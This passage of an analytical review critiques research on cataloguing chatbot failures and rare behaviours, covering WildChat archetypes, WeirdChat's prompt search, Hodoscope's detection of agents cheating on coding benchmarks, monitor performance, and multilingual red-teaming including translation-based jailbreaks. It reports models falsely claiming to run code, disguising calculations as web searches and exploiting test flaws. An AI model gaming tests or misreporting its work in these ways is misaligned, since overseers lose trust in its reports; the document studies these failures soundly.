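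A conversation could become a mystery failure because the taxonomy lacked a suitable category or because the annotator missed a tag that one of the rules needed. Potts and Sudhof relabelled 2,000 of the conversations with two newer models, and the results provide evidence of the second cause. Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same distribution of archetypes as Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5.2 produced many more mystery failures, which the researchers attribute to its applying fewer tags overall.

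If they are right, the size of the residual category depends partly on how readily an annotator applies tags, so it doesn't directly measure missing categories. The agreement between Opus and Sonnet is also less reassuring because both come from Anthropic, and the only annotator from another company gave a noticeably different result. Reading a sample of the mystery failures would show how many contain a behaviour that deserves its own name.

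In a later revision of the paper, Potts and Sudhof replaced the 28 tags with 63 and had three models apply them. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, without the conversation, and chose the archetypes itself. It found failures in 62,557 of 100,000 conversations, and 79% of these were invisible. Mystery failures almost disappeared, with only 10 conversations in that category, and the researchers conclude that they have relatively few blind spots.

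That conclusion is too strong. The extra tags probably helped the annotator recognise more failures, but its instructions were also to use the mystery failure tag sparingly and to "prefer a specific archetype if one fits even partially". Those instructions will shrink a residual category even if the other categories describe the failures poorly.

The walkaway can also cover most of the remaining failures. It is the most common archetype in the revised version, and it requires an unmet goal and no further message from the user. Every conversation ends without a further message, so nearly any failed conversation with one user message could qualify. The label shows that the user left without identifying what the model did wrong. A more useful measure of coverage would exclude the walkaway and count the invisible failures that still have a specific archetype.

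Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.81 for the walkaway when both worked from the tag reports, but only 0.16 when they read the conversations themselves, where they agreed on 49% of cases. The researchers chose the tag reports because agreement was higher. But two annotators who read the same short summary have less to disagree about, so the higher figure shows mainly that they interpret tags in the same way. They agreed less on the tags themselves, with an average kappa of 0.47 for the 50 tags that describe the model's behaviour.

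The revised paper's figure of 93% agreement on the mystery failure, from a test on 10,000 conversations, also looks wrong. The annotators would have had to disagree on about 700 conversations, which is hard to reconcile with 10 mystery failures in 100,000. The row for the mystery failure closely resembles the one for conversations with no failure, so it may be mislabelled.

### Would newer models fail in the same ways?

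GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 are old models, and a taxonomy of their failures might not fit current ones. Relabelling the data with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 doesn't address this, because the replies are still the ones ChatGPT wrote in 2023 and 2024.

The first version of the paper therefore included an analysis of the causes of the failures. It separated gaps in capability, which a better model should close, from problems of interaction, which might remain. In one case, a teacher asks for 75-word directions for the first meeting of a school group. The model writes generic directions that exceed the limit, without asking about the subject or age group. The task was within the model's capability, so the analysis classed the failure as purely a problem of interaction. In another case, a user asks whether a new employee in Stockholm can take parental leave. The model confidently describes the Swedish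 system but, according to the analysis, omits a minimum period of employment. A better model might include the rule, but the analysis predicts that it would still give legal advice too confidently.

On this basis, an estimated 94% of such failures would persist. This figure is a judgement about replies that nobody had generated, and it assumes that developers improve what a model knows without changing its habits. But developers also train models to ask questions and express uncertainty.

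The revised version replaces the prediction with an experiment. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models answer the same messages. Failures fell from 41.7% of the original replies to under 10%. The tags for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how particular habits changed:

| Tag | Original replies | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without asking for clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% |
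| Makes an assumption without mentioning it | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Stalls the conversation | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Delivers more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |
| Malfunctions | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Answering without asking for clarification was the problem in the teacher's case. The habit persists, but its frequency fell by almost half, so a developer who took the 94% as a forecast of failure rates would have been badly wrong. Excessive answers became more common. None of the eight archetypes is specifically about them, although the drift includes unrequested content.

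The researchers also report that most failures remained invisible and that the distribution of archetypes stayed similar. The first result was almost inevitable, because every conversation had only one user message. The second rests on fewer than 200 failures per model, and single replies leave little or no room for a death spiral, a drift or a partial recovery. The annotator could choose only from the eight existing archetypes, so a new kind of failure would have been assigned to one that fit poorly or labelled a mystery.

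Potts and Sudhof acknowledge the main limits of the experiment. They could not simulate how users would have responded, they used the models without the surrounding product, and people may now ask for different things. A user in 2023 could not ask ChatGPT to spend an hour repairing a program, so finding out how current models fail at such tasks requires new conversations with them.

### How the users shape the results

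A later collection extends WildChat to August 2025. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used the same archetypes to label 26,958 English conversations from it. The newest model was GPT-4.1-mini, so the data are more recent but still dated.

The larger collection also showed how much a few unusual groups can affect a public dataset. In 4,335 of the sampled conversations, people used variations of a prompt for the image generator Midjourney that had spread widely online in 2023. Another 1,654 came from what seems to be an automated character in an online game, whose operator was probably taking advantage of the free service. Together these make up 22% of the sample. The Midjourney conversations all date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the sample from that period, so they probably had a large influence on the original archetype counts too. The researchers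 left both groups out of most of their later analysis, but noted that a company would want to know about them.

Other services attract different uses. When Tamkin and colleagues compared datasets, they found many requests for image prompts in WildChat, while LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, had more conversations that tested what models could do. On Claude.ai, the largest category was web and mobile app development. Their Claude.ai figures and *Values in the Wild* both leave out business customers and people who reach Claude through other companies' software. The two taxonomies therefore don't cover much of the work that companies give to agents.

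How skilled the users are matters as well. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each user's fluency with AI, and compared failures between the groups:

| Fluency | Conversations with a failure | Share of failures that were invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 24% | 85.6% |
| High | 64% | 22.1% |

Multiplying the columns gives invisible failures in about 21% of conversations with the least fluent users and 14% with the most fluent. The fluent users attempted harder tasks, which helps explain why they had more failures overall. A figure such as 78% therefore depends partly on who used WildChat, and could be much lower for the same model with different users.

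The comparison is partly circular, though, because the annotator judged fluency from the same conversations. It treated refining a request as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign that the user lacked it. Users who object to a bad answer will therefore tend to count as fluent, and their objections also make the failure visible. Measuring fluency separately, for example with a questionnaire before the conversation, would show how much of the difference remains.

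## Searching for rare and unexpected behaviours: WeirdChat and Hodoscope

A sample of real conversations will usually miss rare behaviours. Two projects from 2026 look for them actively. WeirdChat searches for prompts that make models behave strangely, while Hodoscope points human reviewers to actions that are unusually common in one group of agents.

### Why ordinary samples miss rare behaviour

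Suppose a chatbot does something in 1 of every 10,000 replies. If the replies are independent, the probability that a sample of *n* replies contains no example is

P(none) = (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 replies (*p* = 0.0001), a random sample of 1,000 replies (*n* = 1,000) will miss it about 90% of the time. A researcher would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single example is also unlikely to produce a category, because clustering programs group repeated patterns, and the chance of finding two or more examples in 1,000 replies is only about 0.5%. Yet a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 100,000 examples in that time.

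A behaviour might occur in 1 in 10,000 replies because every prompt carries the same small risk, or because one prompt in 10,000 triggers it every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a particular prompt produces a behaviour the prompt's "elicitation probability". If all prompts are equally risky, collecting ten replies instead of one to each of 1,000 prompts raises the chance of seeing the behaviour from about 10% to about 63%. If a few prompts carry all the risk, the chance stays at about 10%, because the researcher can only raise it by trying more prompts.

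Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the riskiest prompts. They measured how likely each prompt in a small set was to elicit a behaviour, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the highest in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But researchers have to define a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so they can't use the method to find new categories.

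Very large samples help up to a point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed recent ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their automated audit would have found "calculator hacking", in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search, before GPT-5.1 was released. But OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million, as in the smaller example.

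### How WeirdChat finds behaviours

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 behaviour patterns from six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The models are Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling. The public catalogue, from the research group Transluce, contains over 175,000 transcripts. The work has five main stages.

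1. The researchers choose what to look for. The behaviours fall into five areas: harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, misrepresenting the model's own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation.
2. Software searches for prompts that trigger each behaviour. A "white-box" search, which has access to the model's internals, gradually changes prompts to bring the model closer to the behaviour. A "black-box" search generates and tests prompts in bulk.
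3. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, works through a rubric of yes-or-no questions to decide whether a reply shows the behaviour.
4. The researchers cluster similar prompts into patterns and collect many more replies to estimate how often each pattern produces the behaviour. The rates run from 1% of replies to nearly all of them.
5. A language model ranks the entries by how surprising or dangerous they are, which gives each pattern an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have.

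The second stage is difficult because a search needs some sign of progress. If a behaviour almost never occurs, nearly every prompt scores zero, so promising prompts look the same as useless ones. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher described an earlier solution that uses a mathematical lower bound on the behaviour's probability to give the search a smoother score to improve.

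Some of the results are merely odd. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and Inkling made a sexual advance in reply to a question about cleaning grout. Others are dangerous, including replies that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. The prompts in these examples read like ordinary requests, so a user could plausibly send something similar without trying to provoke the model.

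WeirdChat combines the top-down and bottom-up methods. The researchers first chose the areas of concern and wrote the rubrics, then searched for patterns. The search can therefore find that a model makes sexual advances in conversations about housework, which nobody would have listed in advance. It is much less likely to find a kind of behaviour that has no rubric, because the judge has no instructions to mark it. The reply in Russian doesn't obviously belong to any of the five areas, so either the researchers searched for more than the list suggests or they noticed it by chance.

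The researchers formed the 1,300 patterns by clustering prompts rather than behaviours, so one behaviour that several kinds of prompt can trigger may appear as several patterns. Grouping by prompt is useful to a developer who wants to know where a model goes wrong, but it makes the catalogue look more varied than a list of behaviours would.

### Where the search can go wrong

A search selects for replies that the judge accepts, and some of these don't show the behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their search often exploited gaps in the rubrics, especially for hard-to-trigger behaviours. Under their first rubric for self-harm, for example, an innocuous suggestion counted as harmful advice.

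A judge's false reports distort results most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 replies and the judge wrongly reports it in 1 of 1,000. Testing many replies will then produce about ten false reports for every true one, even though the judge is right 99.9% of the time.

To close the gaps, a person labelled transcripts that a search with a draft rubric had found. Where the judge disagreed, a language model revised the rubric, and the process continued until the judge's labels consistently matched the person's. This should remove many false reports. It is probably worse at finding real examples that the judge rejects, because the person reviewed transcripts from the search, which favours replies the judge accepts.

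The choice of judge adds to this concern because the judge, Gemma 4 31B, is also one of the six models in the study. Gemma may have habits that it doesn't flag as problems, either in its own replies or in those of similar models. Detailed yes-or-no questions reduce the risk because they leave less to the judge's discretion. Having a model from another developer judge a sample of the rejected replies would show how much risk remains.

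WeirdChat covers only behaviour that follows a single user message. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a behaviour that this leaves out. Gemma3-27b-it, an older Gemma model, expresses apparent emotional distress only after several exchanges with a user. The single-message format also excludes the drift and the death spiral from Potts and Sudhof's list, and most of what agents do over a long task.

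The restriction to open-weight models matters too, because many people use closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The white-box search can't run on these without the developer's help, but the black-box search could, so this limitation would be easier to fix.

Kane and colleagues also provide some outside evidence that the search works. The search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not. In about a million attempts, it had found none that made the model lash out angrily at a user, and in about 920,000, none that made it recommend hard drugs.

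Kane and colleagues trained the same model on 500 examples of each behaviour while updating only a small share of the trainable weights. They expected a model to need less training to show a behaviour it already tended towards. When they updated 5% of the weights, the model's score for false claims about running code reached 64% of its score after full training, compared with zero for the other two behaviours.

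This agrees with the search, but it covers only three behaviours in one model, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false results. A million failed attempts are good evidence that a behaviour is hard to trigger with one message, but they don't rule out the behaviour in longer conversations or with kinds of prompt the search never tried.

### Why a catalogue doesn't give frequencies

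WeirdChat's rates are easy to misread. If a pattern has a rate of 50%, half the replies to those particular prompts show the behaviour. Its frequency in ordinary use also depends on how often people send such prompts:

frequency = sum over all prompts of P(prompt) × P(behaviour given the prompt)

Suppose one behaviour appears in 50% of replies to a kind of message that makes up one in ten million, and another appears in 1% of replies to a kind that makes up one in a thousand. The catalogue would give the first behaviour the higher rate. But the first kind of message adds only 1 case per 20 million messages to that behaviour's overall frequency, while the second kind adds 1 case per 100,000 to the other's, or 200 times as many.

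Prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave can even be a poor guide to whether a problem is growing. Williams and colleagues compared such prompts with their simulated conversations. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The chosen prompts predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance.

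In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tried to find extreme replies and estimate how likely they are. Their method, RARETRAP, starts with random prompts and keeps a fixed share that produce the most extreme replies. It then varies those prompts and repeats the selection. If it keeps a tenth at each of four steps, replies as extreme as the final ones have an estimated probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers estimated some probabilities with as few as 200 replies.

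This works for behaviours that come in degrees, such as excessive length and repetition, the two in the study. It would be harder to apply to a false claim about running code, which a reply either contains or doesn't. RARETRAP also builds its prompts from random numbers, so its probabilities apply to those artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating these probabilities as frequencies in real use.

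Williams and colleagues suggest another approach for future work, which is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. If researchers sampled medical conversations at 100 times their normal rate, for example, they would count each failure there as one-hundredth of a case. They would need to know how common such conversations are, which a company can usually work out from its own records. WeirdChat's prompts came from a search, so nobody knows how common they are among real users.

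### Hodoscope compares groups of agents

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) designed *Hodoscope* to find suspicious patterns in existing records of agents' work without needing a definition of the behaviour. People then decide whether anything is wrong. They didn't rely on a judge model because it could miss the problem. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from an agent that was exploiting a flaw in a test, Claude labelled it "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they had described the flaw.

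Hodoscope splits each record into single actions, such as opening or editing a file. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out names and details specific to the project. The program computes embeddings of the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. It then compares how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For group *g* out of *K* groups, the difference at a point is

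difference = density of g − average density of the other K − 1 groups

Red areas on the map have a high positive difference, and a reviewer can click any point to read the original action. The program can also suggest an order for reviewing actions. It prioritises actions that are in red areas and far from those already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading near-copies of one action.

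Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on over 63,000 actions from three sets of coding tasks. In two sets they compared different models. In the third, based on ImpossibleBench, they compared GPT-5's behaviour on ordinary tasks and on tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

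| Test | Share of the group's actions that were confirmed cases | Random order | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Full Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 62 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 4 | 3 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23, but comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, a version that simply favoured the group's most common kinds of action did almost as well.

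The Commit0 result is the most impressive because the problem was new. Using Hodoscope, the researchers found a flaw that let agents copy the original code instead of writing their own. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. The scores are consistent with a test of only 16 tasks, on which 12.5 points would be two tasks. The smaller drops could be partly chance, but MiniMax-M2.5's drop is harder to explain that way.

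These behaviours were unexpected but not rare. Even the least common made up 1.1% of the group's actions, over 100 times the example rate of 1 in 10,000. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour found in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope also can't find a behaviour that isn't in the records, whereas WeirdChat can create the conditions for one to occur.

### Behaviour that every group shares

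Like LOT, which compares two models, Hodoscope compares groups and so misses behaviour they share. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Hodoscope loses much of its advantage when a misbehaviour is equally common in all groups. A shared behaviour can still stand out if one group does it more often, as happened with MiniMax-M2.5.

If all current models share a habit, a researcher might find it by comparing them with older models, or by comparing one model's behaviour on two kinds of task. These comparisons would miss a habit that is equally common in every available model and task. To find such a habit, somebody would have to read a sample chosen without regard to differences between groups.

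Hodoscope can also miss behaviour because it focuses on single actions. A false statement to the user at the end of a task may not be an action on the map. The map also wouldn't readily show a pattern that depends on order, such as the one that Gao and colleagues noticed in Act-ONOMY's labels, where an agent recognised that it couldn't test its changes and then submitted them anyway. The summaries help to group similar actions from different projects, and without them the reviewer had to read 31 actions instead of 3 on SWE-bench. But they can also remove the detail that makes an action suspicious.

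Once people have found a new behaviour, they can add it to the instructions for an automated monitor. Zhong and colleagues did this with six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench. The examples helped weaker monitors, raising GPT-4.1's AUC from 0.68 to 0.71, but made the strongest monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples made it focus on particular kinds of cheating and miss others. A longer list of known behaviours can therefore make a capable annotator less likely to detect behaviours that aren't on it.

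### Clustering free descriptions

LLM-driven feature discovery works without a target behaviour or a comparison group. It splits each transcript into the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the model's replies. An annotator model writes 10 to 20 short descriptions of whatever is notable in each part. A program then clusters the descriptions for each part separately, and a language model names each cluster after reading 100 of its descriptions.

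In a short exploratory project, researchers applied this method to 100,000 chat transcripts and obtained about 20,000 features. Some described behaviour in Google's Gemini models that would interest a safety researcher. The models sometimes reasoned about how much text they could still write or whether a situation was real or a role-play, and sometimes got stuck in endless loops. Many other features were topics or formats, such as Portuguese text, because the instructions allowed anything notable.

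The researchers tested whether features of the user's messages could predict features of the model's reasoning and replies. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The best score was 0.89, for replies about website status codes, which were easy to predict when the user had mentioned web software. Most features were hard to predict. The test therefore gives little evidence about what causes the more interesting behaviours, and it doesn't measure how many behaviours the method missed. The researchers also didn't compare the method with others.

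The annotator sees only one part of a transcript at a time. Like the annotator in the CoT Encyclopedia, it can't tell when a reply ignores the user's question. It also can't tell when a reply contradicts the reasoning before it.

Rare behaviour is a problem here too. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 transcripts would appear in about ten of the 100,000. The annotator might not mention it each time, because its instructions discourage descriptions that fit only a few examples. Even if it did, the program would probably merge the ten descriptions into a broader group, since each cluster combines dozens or hundreds on average.

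The method might find more in transcripts from an active search, such as WeirdChat's, which are public. WeirdChat's rubrics record only the behaviours that the researchers were looking for. Clustering free descriptions of the same replies could reveal other behaviours that the search produced by accident. Replies that the judge rejected could also be included, if the researchers kept them.

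## Taxonomies made in English and behaviour in other languages

Many of the taxonomies described so far rest on English prompts and replies. Potts and Sudhof, for example, used only the English conversations in WildChat. Such a taxonomy can fail in another language in three ways:

- A behaviour can occur at a different rate. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reproduce an older test in which the chatbot Vicuna scored 94.0 for harmlessness in English and 18.4 in Bengali.
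- An annotator can misjudge a category that already exists. In Vietnam, where people generally respect the old more than the young, age bias often works against the young. An annotator who takes "age bias" to mean prejudice against older people would miss it.
- A behaviour can have no category. IndoSafety, an Indonesian safety benchmark, has a category for misinterpreting Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, point out that two established lists of harms, from MLCommons and Llama Guard, have no equivalent.

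These problems need different remedies but can look alike in a table of results. The table will show few or no insults about caste if the model rarely makes them, if the annotator doesn't recognise them, or if nobody created a category for them.

### What translated prompts can find

Mustafa and Wu found that researchers make multilingual safety tests mainly by translating English material. Translation changes the language of a request but keeps its content and category. Researchers can then measure whether a known behaviour is more or less common in the new language, but the translated requests are unlikely to elicit behaviours missing from the English taxonomy.

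*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the best-known result of this kind, from 2023. Translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little digital text raised their success rate against a leading model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. This was an important discovery about how often safeguards fail, and it required no new categories.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud built on *jeonse*, the Korean system in which a tenant pays the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. One test prompt asks how to forge a property register so that a building seems to have no earlier mortgages. Translating a general English prompt about scams would not produce this one. Swapping local details into English prompts helps little more than translation does. Mustafa and Wu cite a dataset whose builders replaced American Social Security numbers with Indian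 Aadhaar numbers but kept the Western categories.

Translation can distort the rates too. LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, reports errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones before refinement cut these figures to 12% and 3%. In another study, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some of the rest.

A low rate may also mean that the model can't do what the prompt asks. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Choi and colleagues found a similar problem with CroissantLLM, a small French model. It gave unsafe replies to only 8.0% of their attack prompts, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. A taxonomy with only "safe" and "unsafe" categories would have made the model look cautious.

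*A Translational Note* treats its machine-translated results as a lower bound on the problem, because other researchers fully adapted prompts to African languages and found that English-centred safety filters became much less accurate. This is plausible, but a bad translation could lower the rate of harmful replies by confusing the model, or raise it by disguising a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

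*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that literal translations and culturally adapted prompts had similar representations inside the models it examined, and that both were only weakly connected to the representations associated with safety in English. Translated prompts may therefore be a fair test of whether English safety training carries over to other languages, even though they are a poor source of new categories.

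### How much research covers other languages

Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read nearly 300 papers and discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with language model safety. The rest divide as follows:

| Year | English only | Other languages, alone or with English |
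|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 |

Of the 218 papers, 169 (78%) cover only English. Choi and colleagues put the figure at over 90%, citing a survey of nearly 300 publications, evidently this one, but its counts don't support that figure. The gap between the number of English-only papers and the number covering other languages grew from 5 to 83, while the share covering other languages stayed at about 23% in the last two years.

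Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Many smaller languages appeared only in large multilingual comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages, and anything peculiar to Afrikaans is easy to miss in a comparison that broad. About half of the English-only papers never named the language, so a reader might assume their findings apply to all languages.

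The survey stops at 2024, covers one group of conferences and counts papers rather than taxonomies. Mustafa and Wu looked at categories more directly, scoring 27 safety benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 on where their harm categories came from. According to their table, 12 benchmarks apply a Western list unchanged, 8 adapt one with local additions, and 7 derive their categories locally. A second rater who scored a sample agreed fairly well on this point (weighted kappa 0.71).

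### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the exercise in enough detail to show how the categories came about.

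At the main event, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies tested four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23-8B and SEA-LION, which was built for South-East Asia. The specialists came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. They first wrote English prompts set in their own cultures, then prompts in a regional language. Another 308 people took part online.

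The organisers held two workshops beforehand to decide which biases to look for. They started from the nine categories in BBQ, an American test of social bias, but replaced physical appearance with geography. Participants gave examples of each bias from their countries and voted on the most important ones. The final exercise had four shared categories (gender, geography or national identity, race or religion or ethnicity, and socio-economic status) and a fifth for biases specific to one country.

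BBQ's list would have missed at least two of the priorities:

- Caste was India's first choice. Participants gave examples such as the belief that Brahmins are more intelligent.
- Geography, meaning prejudice about regions within a country, was among the top three in five of the nine countries. Vietnamese participants ranked it first and described northerners' reputation for stinginess.

An annotator using BBQ could have classified some of these cases as socio-economic status or ethnicity, but would have lost the distinction. IMDA presents physical appearance as unique to South Korea, although BBQ already includes it and only the organisers' list had left it out.

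Other cases needed local knowledge more than a new category. When a participant asked in English for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, a model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. Taxonomies already include racial bias, but an annotator who didn't recognise the names would see nothing wrong.

In a Thai example, the tester gave a false, insulting meaning for an idiom about an old chicken and a snakehead fish, and the model repeated it. Thais often use the idiom for somebody clever or experienced. The participants flagged the reply for its negative view of women, but the exercise had no category for the model's acceptance of a false premise. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly criticises existing multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as a choice between refusing and complying, which misses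 cases where a model goes along with a dangerous premise.

Models in the exercise also sometimes replied in the wrong language or mixed several languages in one answer. This behaviour was unrelated to bias, and none of the five categories covered it. IMDA lists it among the limitations of the exercise, because models' uneven ability in regional languages makes their safety harder to test, but it is also a finding about how models behave in languages such as Thai or Malay.

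Such patterns had little chance of becoming categories, because the analysts ran clustering software only on the English replies, and only within each existing category. They read the regional-language replies by hand. IMDA's follow-up, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries but focused on data leakage, so it did not extend the list of biases.

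### What the counts measure

Participants flagged replies they considered biased, and annotators then accepted or rejected them. The table shows how many the annotators accepted at the main event.

| Category | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47.2%) | 245 of 352 (69.6%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (48.9%) | 214 of 330 (64.8%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (55.6%) | 190 of 298 (63.8%) |
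| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46.2%) | 186 of 281 (66.2%) |
| Specific to one country | 35 of 79 (44.3%) | 92 of 119 (77.3%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49.2%) | 927 of 1,380 (67.2%) |

These percentages are weak evidence for IMDA's suggestion that the models' safeguards may work less well outside English, though the suggestion may be true. The table counts only replies that participants had already flagged, although the report at one point describes the 55.6% as a share of all prompts. If a model gave a thousand unobjectionable answers in Korean, the table would include none of them. The participants also wrote different prompts for each model, and many were presumably more fluent in the regional language.

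The two halves also had different judges. IMDA staff scored the English replies, while one annotator per country scored those in its regional language. The gap between English and regional-language replies was 33 percentage points for country-specific biases and 8 to 22 points for the others. Staff in Singapore may have been less likely than native annotators to recognise a prejudice from another country, which could explain the larger gap. This can't be determined from the data, because the two groups didn't score the same replies.

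IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users, and so also concludes that bias is not uncommon in everyday use. But participants earned points for each biased reply, and their guide suggested tactics such as presenting a prejudice as a long-standing tradition. Some prompts forced a choice, such as one in Hindi that said a neighbour cooked smelly food and asked for her home region in one word. The model answered "Uttar Pradesh". IMDA acknowledges that models may sometimes pick the first option in such questions, and recommends reversing the order of the options to check.

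The exercise is therefore better evidence of which categories people in these countries consider important than of how often models show each bias. Even for that purpose, six specialists per country is a small group, and Hindi was the only Indian language at the main event.

### When the annotator works in only one language

A difference in annotator accuracy can look exactly like a difference in behaviour. The rate an annotator reports is

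observed rate = (true rate × share of real cases found) + ((1 − true rate) × share of other replies wrongly flagged)

Suppose a model insults people in 10% of its replies in each of two languages. In the first language, the annotator finds 90% of the insults and wrongly flags 2% of other replies, so it reports a rate of 10.8%. In the second, it finds 20% and wrongly flags 1%, so it reports 2.9%. A reader would conclude that the model is almost four times as rude in the first language.

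Real differences between languages can be larger. Mustafa and Wu cite tests of WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, on a Singaporean benchmark. Its F1 was 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32% on Tamil. The low Tamil score is unsurprising because WildGuard's builders had evaluated it only in English, but anybody who used it to compare Singlish replies with Tamil ones would mostly be measuring differences in the classifier's accuracy, not in the replies. Developers of newer classifiers claim to cover up to 119 languages, but according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the training data relies heavily on machine-translated English. Models that judged text in 28 languages also had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as subtle slights.

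Filters also commonly block harmless queries. One kind blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. It blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that switched between languages.

Annotators don't always agree less in languages with fewer resources. In a set of hate speech datasets, agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.633 for Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.366 for English. An agreement figure for English therefore can't stand in for other languages. The gap doesn't show that Bodo speakers are better annotators, because the Bodo examples were easier on average.

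Few studies report agreement in a form that would help. Choi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgements with those of one native speaker in each of seven countries. They report a pooled kappa of 0.66 for harmful replies and 0.75 for cultural awareness. Leaving out India and the UAE barely changes these figures, which is mildly reassuring, but pooling could still hide weak agreement in one language. The comparison did not include France, Indonesia or Türkiye.

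### Separating language from culture

The example of the Singaporean prisoners shows that a taxonomy can fail on a culture even when the conversation is in English. Choi and colleagues provide some evidence on whether language or culture matters more. They wrote requests in which the user is about to break a local norm without realising it, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. They checked whether models mentioned the problem.

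For seven countries, the models received the same situations in the local language and in English. Their responses showed awareness of the problem in about 47.5% of cases in either language. Within each country, the results for the two languages differed by at most 6.3 percentage points, while local-language averages ranged from 37.7% for India to 59.8% for South Korea. The country whose norms were involved therefore seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. However, the Indian situations may have been harder, and the result covers only awareness of norms.

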